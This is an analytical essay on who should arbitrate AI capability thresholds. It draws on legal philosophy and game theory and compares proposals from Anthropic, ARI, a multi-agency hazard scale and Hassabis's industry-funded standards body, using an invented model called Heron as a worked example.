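None of these writers was discussing AI. The applications that follow are inferences from their arguments, and some of the writers might well reject them.

AI developers are in roughly the position of Hart's imagined society. They have plenty of rules in their safety frameworks but no procedure for settling doubts about them. The case for settlement is strongest where several answers are reasonable and most of the harm comes from not having a common one. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic measure uplift against baselines from different years. Both choices are defensible, but outsiders can't compare the results. An arbiter that picked one of these baselines, even the slightly worse one, would probably do more good than harm. The same goes for whether a developer should compare the threshold with its best estimate or with the upper end of the confidence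 interval.

The argument is harder to make for the level at which a threshold is set, because a threshold that is far too high stays dangerous even if every developer adopts it. By contrast, choosing which side of the road to drive on is what game theorists call a coordination problem, and either side is fine provided everyone uses the same one.

Alexander and Schauer also draw support from the existence of an earlier text, which an AI arbiter would lack. They say that obedience to a mistaken interpretation of a settlement is easier to justify than the original settlement, and that their case is strongest when the only question is whether an interpretation is correct. The Supreme Court has a constitution to interpret, but the EU's AI Act and California's law leave capability thresholds largely to developers. An arbiter that chose 20 percentage points of uplift for Heron, the invented model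 from earlier, would therefore be making the original decision itself. If ministers first set the tolerable risk at one biological attack a century, and an expert body then worked out that this meant 20 points, the body's job would be closer to a court's. Obedience to its mistakes would be easier to justify, because ministers with a mandate would already have made the value judgement.

Brandeis's distinction between law and fact weakens the argument for the expert body's half of that work. The 20-point threshold rests on factual guesses about the number of attempts and the chance of success, which new evidence can overturn. By his reasoning, a finding that Heron fell below the threshold could end the dispute about Heron, but the estimates behind the threshold should carry much less weight for the next model. The tolerable level of risk could reasonably stand for longer, since it is mainly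 a choice about values.

But an arbiter that reopened its estimates for every model would settle very little. The comparison with electric current suggests a partial answer. Developers could plan more easily around a threshold that moved from 20 points to 18 and then 17 than around one that stayed at 20 for five years and suddenly dropped to 10. They would also need to see the arbiter's reasoning. Alexander and Schauer complained that the Supreme Court issued too few clear rules to guide anyone outside the case. An arbiter that announced only that Heron gave no "significant" uplift would have the same fault.

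Raz's test gives different results for different developers. A small company without biologists would almost certainly do better to adopt a competent arbiter's laboratory test than to invent its own. Heron's developer knows more about Heron than any arbiter does and could argue that it would do worse by deferring. But it also wants to sell Heron, and a well-informed judge with a large stake in the answer may be less reliable than a moderately informed judge with none. Whether the developer's knowledge outweighs the effect of its stake is an empirical question that the developer is badly placed to answer. Alexander and Schauer's argument avoids this question because it requires only that developers as a group do better under the arbiter, even if a developer that really was more careful than the arbiter would do worse.

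That drawback is small if the arbiter sets a common floor. A developer that thinks the threshold too lax can hold its model back without disobeying anyone, so it never faces Lincoln's choice. A developer that thinks the threshold too strict might sincerely believe it faces that choice, but it would also profit from following its conscience, so the arbiter would have good reason to insist. Governments that consider the floor too lax are less protected, because a country can ban a model at home and still suffer an attack by someone who used it abroad.

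Deference to the arbiter also has to be limited to dangers it has ruled on. Peabody's point about senators applies more strongly to developers, who may see a new ability during training, months before any outside body has a test for it. A developer that waited for a ruling before taking precautions like those OpenAI took with Astra would be less safe than one with no arbiter.

The greatest difference from the legal cases lies in correction. Suppose that an arbiter sets the threshold at 20 points, expecting five attempted attacks a year, and that the true number is ten. By the risk model used for Heron, a model just below the threshold would then add almost

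10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.02 attacks per year,

twice the tolerable 0.01. If the arbiter notices and fully corrects the mistake within a year, the error has cost about 0.01 expected attacks. If correction takes eighteen years, as it did for the income tax ruling that Brandeis described, the cost is about 0.18. And the correction may not work. If the developer has published the model's weights, people will keep their copies whatever the arbiter decides later. Brandeis could tolerate serious errors in matters where a legislature was able to put them right, and no legislature can recall a downloaded model or undo an epidemic.

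Overly strict thresholds are usually easier to correct. They delay useful research and cost the developer money, and some of those losses are permanent, but a later ruling can still allow the model's release. An arbiter that took Brandeis's proviso seriously would therefore set its first thresholds cautiously and arrange to revise them quickly.

Alexander and Schauer's concession about very bad settlements also applies to a floor that is too lax. Such a floor does little harm if developers keep applying their own stricter standards, but it is worse than no floor if they treat it as permission. Heron's chief executive added a filter against dangerous biology requests even though the measured uplift was only 17 points, because nobody was sure that 20 was the right threshold. If an arbiter had declared that it was, the product team would have had a good argument for leaving the filter out.

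## When an arbiter's ruling changes what developers do

Alexander and Schauer gave developers a reason to obey an arbiter they think is mistaken, but developers may not act on it. Schauer himself later argued in *The Force of Law* that most people will not change their behaviour without the threat of coercion, according to Rasmusen's review essay *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (2015). Other theorists think an unenforced ruling can still change what people do by changing what they expect of one another.

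Which view fits AI depends on how much a developer gains by following a ruling, compared with breaking it, when its rivals follow it. We can compare the possibilities using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In the tables below, two developers, A and B, each choose a strict or lax threshold without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's. The numbers are invented.

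### When any common standard will do

Suppose meeting the strict threshold costs hardly more than meeting the lax one, and both companies mainly want results that customers and insurers can compare.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A lax | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a pure coordination game with two obvious equilibria, outcomes in which neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. Both developers are strict in one and lax in the other, and the numbers don't favour either outcome.

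People often solve such problems better than chance. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing in advance. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called answers like these focal points, because they stand out and each person expects the other to choose them. The philosopher David Lewis argued that this strictly requires common knowledge, in which everyone believes something, believes that everyone else believes it, and so on without end. In practice, a step or two of this reasoning is probably enough.

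McAdams (2000) argued in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* that a legal rule can create a focal point merely by being public. He cites an experiment in which pairs of players chose among three equally good options. They matched 40 per cent of the time when left alone and 98 per cent when the experimenters recommended one option. By this reasoning, a developer could adopt an arbiter's threshold just because it expects another developer to use it, even if it doesn't think the threshold is the better one.

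But the recommendation has to stand out. McAdams imagines a society choosing among three systems of measurement, each with many supporters. One more endorsement would change nothing unless it came from someone distinctive. AI developers already hear from several governments, research groups and an industry association, so a single recognised body would have an advantage. It could be private. McAdams accepts that private institutions can also create focal points, and Rasmusen reports Schauer's view that industry associations could settle standards of this kind.

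### When each developer wants a different standard

Now suppose A has built its tests around the strict threshold and B around the lax one. Each still prefers a common standard to none, but whichever company has to switch will need to rework its tests.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A lax | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after an example about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Rasmusen thinks labelling organic lettuce may be a similar case. All producers benefit from an official definition of "organic", but each wants the definition it already uses.

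If neither developer can predict the other, in equilibrium each chooses its preferred threshold three times in four. They then match only three times in eight, and each gains 0.75 on average. If an arbiter rules for the lax threshold, B gains 3 and A gains 1, which is less than A wanted but more than the 0.75 it could expect without a ruling. A would gain nothing by holding out alone, so it complies even without a penalty. A ruling for the strict threshold would hold just as well, but A would gain more than B. Both companies therefore have good reason to lobby the arbiter. The table leaves out the public, which may care a great deal about which company succeeds.

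In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) tested recommendations in a game with sharper conflict. Each player gained most by insisting while the other gave way, and both lost money if both insisted. Of the 103 students in the experiment, eight made recommendations instead of playing. The table gives the share of choices that matched the recommendation. For groups that received no recommendation, it gives the share that matched the one the other groups received.

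| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| A spinner | 65% |
| A leader chosen at random | 74% |
| A leader chosen for a high quiz score | 76% |

Even an obviously random device had an effect, and the two kinds of leader did about equally well. This suggests that an arbiter's visibility matters more than its qualifications, although a quiz about election results is a poor stand-in for expertise in biology. The students were also playing for a dollar or two a round, whereas a developer might lose a product.

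In another experiment that McAdams describes, two players could share ten points equally or split them 7–3 in either direction. When the experimenters recommended the same lopsided split in every round, more than half of the players ignored it and shared the points equally. When the recommendation favoured each side in turn, all of them eventually followed it. A developer would probably accept losing some rulings, but might stop complying if the arbiter always favoured the same competitor. Schelling made a similar point about the white line down the middle of a road, which can stray well to one side before the drivers with less room stop respecting it.

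### When each developer gains by cheating

In the third case, strict safeguards are expensive and a lax developer takes customers from a strict one. Both developers would still rather be strict together than lax together, because a disaster would hurt them.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax and nothing by being strict. B faces the same choice, so both end up lax with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being strict. Even if an arbiter announces the strict threshold and both companies sincerely welcome it, each still gains by breaking it.

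A penalty changes this. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by being lax. If inspectors catch a lax developer with probability *d* and fine it *F*, A does better to be strict when

*d* × *F* > 1.

If one cheat in four is caught, the fine must exceed 4, the most a cheat can earn. If none are caught, no fine is large enough to deter cheating.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theory scenarios, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a milder game, the stag hunt or assurance game. Raising the gain from being strict together from 3 to 5 turns the table above into a stag hunt. A then prefers to be strict if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to be strict. An arbiter could succeed in this game by giving each company good evidence about the other, without fining anyone.

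Outsiders cannot easily tell which game the companies are in. Anthropic has said that it cannot follow its own recommendations for the industry unless others do, but that statement would make sense in either game. A company that intended to cheat would also have reason to say that it would be strict if its rivals were.

The size of the danger matters too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development always earns more in the current round but adds to the risk that a company loses all its winnings at the end. Two companies that are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two that are always unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the risk each has built up. Safety is better for the pair only if *p* is above about 13 per cent. Below that, the companies have no shared problem for an arbiter to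 solve, though people outside them might still have one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result in a model where two firms can watch and respond to each other. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady, slower pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and holding back is not. If it is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

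Their model has no arbiter, but this middle range is where an announcement could plausibly move the firms from racing to restraint. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If the public finds a risk intolerable that seems low to the firms, an arbiter would need penalties. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

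### Penalties without a government

Customers and business partners can sometimes impose the penalty themselves. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models two buyers who deal with the same seller. In an example with invented numbers, each buyer pays $10 million in advance and the seller spends $6 million to fill each order. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $6 million. If only that buyer then boycotts the seller for one round, the seller loses $4 million in profit, which is too little to deter it. If both buyers boycott, it loses $8 million, more than it saved by cheating.

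The buyers can't confer, and each has its own idea of what counts as cheating. They can boycott together only if some institution classifies deliveries publicly and consistently, and its rulings match each buyer's own judgment often enough to make the boycott worth joining. McAdams gives medieval Iceland as an example of private enforcement. It had courts but no police, so the winner of a case relied on relatives to carry out the judgment.

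Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could treat a developer the same way if an arbiter found it in breach. But in the model, everyone can see what the seller delivered, whereas outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company. The buyers in the model are also protecting themselves, while a bank that buys access to an AI system is not the most likely victim of a biological attack and might prefer a lax developer's cheaper product.

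### Five separate mistakes or one shared mistake

Even if every developer obeys the arbiter, the ruling may be wrong. Suppose that five developers set their own thresholds, and that each has a 0.2 chance of setting one that is too lax, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is too lax is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

If one arbiter with the same 0.2 chance of error decides for all five, the chance that at least one developer is lax is only 0.20. But the expected number of lax developers is one in both cases, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. The arbiter leaves the average amount of error unchanged and replaces frequent single mistakes with an occasional common error, which all five developers make at once because they follow the same standard.

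| Arrangement | At least one lax | Expected number lax | All five lax | Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers decide separately | 67% | 1 | 0.03% | 1.8 |
| One arbiter decides for all | 20% | 1 | 20% | 5 |
| An arbiter sets a common floor and developers still judge for themselves | 13% | 0.2 | 0.006% | 0.36 |
| An arbiter follows the majority of five independent evaluators | 6% | 0.29 | 6% | 1.4 |

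If one lax developer is enough to cause a disaster, having an arbiter decide is much better than having each developer decide separately. It would still be better if the arbiter were wrong three times as often as each developer. This may be true of biology, because an attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model.

If each lax developer adds the same amount of harm, the two arrangements do equally well. Ordinary cybercrime, with its many separate losses, is probably closer to this case. Separate decisions do better if harm grows faster than the number of lax developers, as in the last column. That could happen if careful developers help contain the damage lax ones cause, because if every developer made the same error, none would be left to help.

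Separate decisions can also expose mistakes. Among five independent developers, a lax one almost always has a stricter rival, and the difference may lead outsiders to ask questions. Suppose such a disagreement has probability *s* of leading to a correction before any harm occurs. The chance of a harmful mistake is then about 0.67 × (1 − *s*), which is below the arbiter's 0.20 only if *s* exceeds 0.7, a demanding requirement. For example, OpenAI's cyber thresholds have been public since April 2025, and the contrast has not led Anthropic to adopt one.

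The last two arrangements in the table do better than a lone arbiter on every measure. Under a common floor, a developer is too lax only if the floor is too lax and the developer's own judgement also fails. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13. If developers stop judging for themselves and treat meeting the floor as enough, the chance rises back to 0.20. An arbiter that follows the majority of five evaluators errs only when at least three of them do, about 6 per cent of the time.

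These results depend heavily on mistakes being independent. Developers read one another's frameworks and face similar commercial pressure, so their mistakes probably cluster. Five evaluators who all relied on the same flawed laboratory test would be no better than one. The calculation also ignores thresholds that are too strict. Such thresholds can keep useful models from people who need them, and a common floor doesn't make them looser.

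### Convention, fact and value

The calculation assumes that each threshold has a right answer, but some disputes are about convention, such as which baseline year to use for measuring uplift. A single arbiter has little to get wrong in those disputes.

Other questions are factual, such as how many people would attempt a biological attack with a model's help. A ruling can set the estimate that developers use, but it cannot change the actual number. Developers who rely on the same estimate run a serious risk of sharing the same error, so second opinions from independent evaluators are worth paying for.

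Neither an experiment nor another laboratory's opinion can settle a dispute about value, such as whether one expected biological attack a century is too many. Someone who loses that argument has been outvoted but not proved wrong. The choice should therefore be judged by who made it, on whose behalf, and whether the people who bear the risk can replace whoever made it.

Most real disputes mix convention with questions of fact and decisions about caution. When testers give novices one hour of practice with Heron, the invented model from earlier, the one-hour figure is partly a convention, but it is also a guess about how long attackers would practise and a decision about how cautious to be when nobody knows. Rasmusen points out that even the definition of organic lettuce isn't purely conventional, because some definitions serve shoppers better than others and officials have to find out which.

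Arbiters and developers may both be tempted to present a value judgement as a measurement, because the public finds measurements harder to dispute. This would be more difficult if the arbiter published the level of risk it considers tolerable separately from its factual estimates.

### Conditions for a gain

A ruling on the baseline year may need little more than publicity and general acceptance. A threshold that costs developers money has to meet all of these conditions:

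1. Acceptance by enough parties. In the five-developer example, suppose one developer ignores the arbiter and keeps its own 0.2 chance of error. The chance that at least one is lax rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and with two holdouts it is 49 per cent. Real holdouts would probably be worse than average, because a developer that is already strict gives up little by joining.
2. Published criteria. Developers cannot converge on a rule they have not seen, such as the testing framework that the White House was still withholding in September 2026. An arbiter can publish the passing score and the method while keeping the test questions secret, so that developers do not train their models on them.
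3. Verifiable compliance. Inspectors need access to models that a company uses only internally. If they look only at released models, a company can build up a hidden lead before they arrive.
4. Penalties where interests conflict. The fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, has to exceed what the developer gains by cheating. A fixed fine that frightens a small company may be trivial to a large one.
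5. Affordable error. Society has to be able to survive the arbiter's worst plausible mistake with every developer making it at once. Where it could not, the arbiter should set only a floor, and developers should keep their own checks above it.
6. Timely revision. Corrections have to be prompt but also predictable. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers join a boycott because they expect the same classification to protect them later. Fixed review dates, with an emergency procedure for new evidence, would let an arbiter change a threshold without making the next one impossible to predict.

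## The case for a government agency with the final word

A developer that gains by keeping its threshold lax will not accept inspections and fines unless someone has the power to compel it. A legislature can give an agency that power over every developer in its territory. A private body without government backing has power only over the companies that join, and companies inclined to cut corners have less reason than others to join.

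Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, adds that voluntary commitments have not lasted. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. The clearest example is Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pledge to pause.

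### Whose risk it is

Even a developer that keeps all its promises is deciding how much danger other people will face. Koessler and colleagues divide that decision into three parts: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty. All three are value judgements, which supports their view that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit. Unlike a company's chief executive, a government that chooses badly can be voted out.

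Regulators in other industries often set two limits. Above the upper limit, nobody may proceed. Below the lower one, nobody has to do more. In between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a regulator set the upper limit for Heron, the invented model, at 0.01 expected attacks a year and the lower one at 0.0001. With the measured uplift of 17 percentage points, Heron adds

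5 × 0.17 × 0.01 = 0.0085 attacks per year,

which is between the two. Heron's chief executive released it with a filter but without tighter security. Under this rule, the company would have to show that tighter security cost far more than it was worth. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the rule vague and think it can make regulators too cautious.

Voters can hold an agency to account only if they can see what it decided. CBS News reported that under the American testing framework of 2026, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. In CBS News polling, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

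An agency can publish a threshold while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that published export-control rules have for decades specified the encryption strength or computer performance that triggers a review, while officials have kept their assessment methods classified.

### Amodei's aviation agency

The best-known proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company that the agency would regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argued that governments should treat the most powerful AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic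 favoured laws that only required disclosure, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have created paperwork while missing the real dangers. He believes that Mythos Preview's hacking ability means this reasoning no longer holds.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes rules for any developer whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator, with access to the models and the uncensored report, would then publish a review and say whether it disagreed. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random.

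Anthropic also wants fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, though the framework does not propose a rate. If inspectors catch one violation in four, and a violation earns a company 2 per cent of its annual revenue, the fine has to exceed 8 per cent of revenue to deter it, whatever the company's size.

On the power to block a release, Anthropic offers lawmakers a list of options. An agency could act if:

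- a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One optional limit would require the agency to go to court for any of these measures. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

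With that last limit, the agency would be much weaker than the one Amodei describes. If the evaluator and Heron's developer both judged that Heron's risk was not significant, the agency could do nothing, even if its own scientists disagreed. The framework gives no number for "significant", so the evaluator would also choose the threshold, and another evaluator could choose a different one for the next model. American aviation regulators, by contrast, use a published figure. Anthropic's agency would have the final word only if lawmakers rejected the limit and let the agency set both the threshold and the test.

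Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending conditions weaken that charge because they exempt small companies. But a growing rival would face the full cost of compliance once it met those conditions, while Anthropic already does much of the required testing and reporting.

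### ARI's federal floor

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes a design that leaves more of the decisions to government. It covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would still write its own safety framework, with its own thresholds. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for all these frameworks and revise those standards on a fixed cycle, using evidence from the companies, independent researchers and the government's testing centre.

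Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms could take over much of the compliance checking once enough competent ones exist. They would never judge whether a framework is good enough, because that judgement helps determine what the next standards should require.

| Job | Anthropic's framework | ARI's blueprint |
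|---|---|---|
| Setting the level | No number; the agency can act on a finding of "significant" risk | The regulator sets minimum standards, and developers write thresholds that meet them |
| Setting the test | Developers choose, and evaluators review | Developers choose, and the regulator decides whether their choice is adequate |
| Making the finding | The developer and an independent evaluator | Government examiners, later with accredited private firms |
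| Ordering the consequence | The agency, or a court at its request | The government, with a court's approval for any emergency order lasting over 72 hours |
| Hearing appeals | Courts, with a fast procedure for developers | Courts, with a fast procedure for emergency orders |

An emergency order could halt development or recall a model immediately. It would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the losing side could appeal. Neither plan describes how a member of the public could contest a threshold as too lax, but both would preserve people's right to sue under state law, because complying would not shield a developer from liability.

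ARI's blueprint would have stopped Heron's Monday release. When people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the blueprint by default halts development or deployment until someone resolves the dispute. This is cautious, but it gives considerable power to anyone entitled to raise a dispute.

The blueprint also forbids the regulator to lower the margin of safety from one cycle to the next. This would protect the standards from lobbying but make an excessively strict margin hard to correct. Suppose new evidence showed that 2.5 people a year, rather than five, would attempt an attack with Heron's help. The regulator could presumably raise the threshold from 20 points to 40, because the expected number of attacks would stay at 0.01 a year. But only Congress could decide that 0.02 was tolerable, by amending the law or letting the whole scheme expire after nine years.

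### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the US defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which define the precautions laboratories take with different pathogens. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it.

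A scale with several steps makes each measurement less decisive. With one threshold at 20 points, Heron, measured at 17, would need no safeguards. With steps at 10 and 20, it would need the filter whether its true score was 17 or 21, and only the extra security would depend on which was right.

Independent examiners would work inside the companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The framework also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories to monitor the work. A resident examiner could learn of a dangerous model while the company was still using it only internally. But examiners who spend years in one company may come to share its outlook. This is a good reason to adopt ARI's proposal to rotate them and restrict job moves between the government and the companies.

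A group of agencies like this would be a single arbiter only if someone could settle disagreements between its members, such as health officials and the Pentagon. Appeals could also be awkward, because a developer contesting its hazard level might be arguing against classified evidence that the judges would need clearance to see.

### Pre-emption

American states can pass their own AI laws unless a federal law displaces, or pre-empts, them. A federal ruling of 20 points for Heron would be final nationwide if Congress pre-empted state thresholds. Otherwise, California could still require 10.

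President Trump urged Congress in June 2026 to pass a law that would override state AI rules, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The year before, Congress had rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A letter quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* repeated the argument for having one body settle the standards, warning that "fragmented oversight" would turn out badly.

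Anthropic would accept pre-emption only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework, and only for specific tasks such as testing for catastrophic risk. ARI would let compliance with a federal rule count as compliance with a state rule if both covered the same conduct and the federal rule protected people at least as well. A stricter state rule would still apply, so ARI's regulator would have the final word only on the minimum standard.

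De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 as requiring transparency, independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems. Those duties alone would not let the government block a release. Unless the Act also granted that power, it would fail Anthropic's condition, and by that standard the states should keep their laws. Under ARI's rule, a federal audit could replace an equally demanding state audit, but the state's other requirements would remain in force. The Act was still a bill in August 2026, and no later report shows that Congress has passed it.

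### What experts preferred in 2024

A survey of experts only partly supports the case for government. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and roughly a quarter of the respondents, who rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 127 answered the questions on who should set thresholds.

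| Who should set thresholds | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents strongly agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), but they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) for checking whether a model had crossed one. They therefore seem to have wanted governments to enforce thresholds without choosing them alone. In the survey's example of the shared arrangement, governments set outer bounds and companies set thresholds within them. Respondents were neutral about this arrangement, which is close to ARI's plan.

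The survey did not ask whether an agency should decide after hearing from a panel, an arrangement many supporters of the panels might accept. Respondents were less keen on input from the general public (0.66) than from researchers (1.43), and some doubted that the public knew enough to contribute. This is in tension with an argument for government that relies on voters. Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, and they ran the survey well before the events of 2026 that changed Amodei's mind.

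### Does government know enough?

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that companies know far more about AI safety than government does. It compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to become safe. Amodei similarly says that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, a difficulty he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

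This objection has little force against government choosing the tolerable level of risk, because technical experts have no special authority over that choice. Koessler and colleagues add that a regulator can set a limit on risk and let companies find safeguards that meet it. The objection is much stronger against government designing tests and judging their results. ARI answers that companies should contribute evidence without writing the standards, and that the agency could use the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Government examiners would also permanently do a share of the examinations so that they could check the private firms' work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body instead.

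An agency could hire good people and still lack good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's rival plan for specifying pre-emption far more fully than measurement methods or threshold definitions. The criticism also applies to Anthropic's and ARI's plans, since neither specifies how much risk is tolerable or how to test for it.

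### Would an agency be too slow?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices known for long waits for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he predicted models would queue for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moved ahead. An international agreement on limits could address his concern about China, but the concern about queues would remain.

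Amodei supplies some evidence for Sacks. In the same essay, he complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he wants faster approval for drugs developed with AI. He defends treating AI itself differently by saying that there he worries more about missing a danger than about delay. That explains why he would accept a slower process, but it does not show that an AI agency would avoid the habits he dislikes in drug regulators.

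Anthropic's framework largely avoids a queue because it does not require the agency to approve each model before release, but the agency might act only after a dangerous model was already in use. ARI's examiners could face a backlog. If developers submit 12 models a year and the government can examine 10, four models will be waiting after two years. A new arrival would then wait 4/10 of a year, or about 146 days, which is longer than the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

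ARI expects this problem. It thinks government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't handle the volume of work, so it would eventually bring in private examiners. The emergency orders it proposes would also let the government stop a dangerous model within hours, but they would not help a developer whose model was on hold over a dispute about its safeguards, and the blueprint sets no deadline for resolving such disputes.

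## The case for an industry-funded standards body

An agency that examines AI models needs staff who understand them, and most such people work for the companies it would examine. American finance addresses this problem with self-regulatory organisations, which are funded by the industry and write and enforce its rules, usually under government supervision. In 2026 this arrangement became the main alternative to a government agency for AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a version without government supervision.

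### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms in the United States under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains that brokerage firms must join FINRA, that the industry funds it, and that its rules have the force of law for members.

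FINRA drafts rules, which the SEC can approve, reject or change. FINRA also inspects firms, investigates suspected violations and disciplines offenders. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that FINRA can expel them. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent connection with one. According to FINRA (2026), the board's chairman in May 2026 was also chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a brokerage.

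The SEC has the final word, but Thomas notes that it rarely uses its power to edit rules, so FINRA probably settles most questions.

### Hassabis's plan

In July 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a similar body for AI, with federal oversight and mostly industry money. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a score on them. Any model that reaches the score counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open. Other models are exempt.
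2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get round safety guardrails, and deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
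4. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter. It consults developers at first but later writes tests of its own and withholds them, so that nobody can train a model on the questions.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis writes only that its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, which draws on an interview with him, reports that independent members would make up a majority.

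The benchmark score determines which models the body reviews. Hassabis does not say how dangerous a model may be and still pass. The body would presumably decide that too, which would make it a single arbiter for the American market as long as its federal overseer did not overrule it.

The thirty-day review period is too short for some tests. One objection to the trial of Heron, the invented model, was that novices practised for an hour, whereas a determined attacker would spend weeks. A trial with six weeks of practice could not finish in thirty days, so the deadline would settle part of the dispute about how to test.

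Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory. Hassabis gives no date for that change and does not say who would decide whether the tests were ready.

### From a supervised body to SAFA

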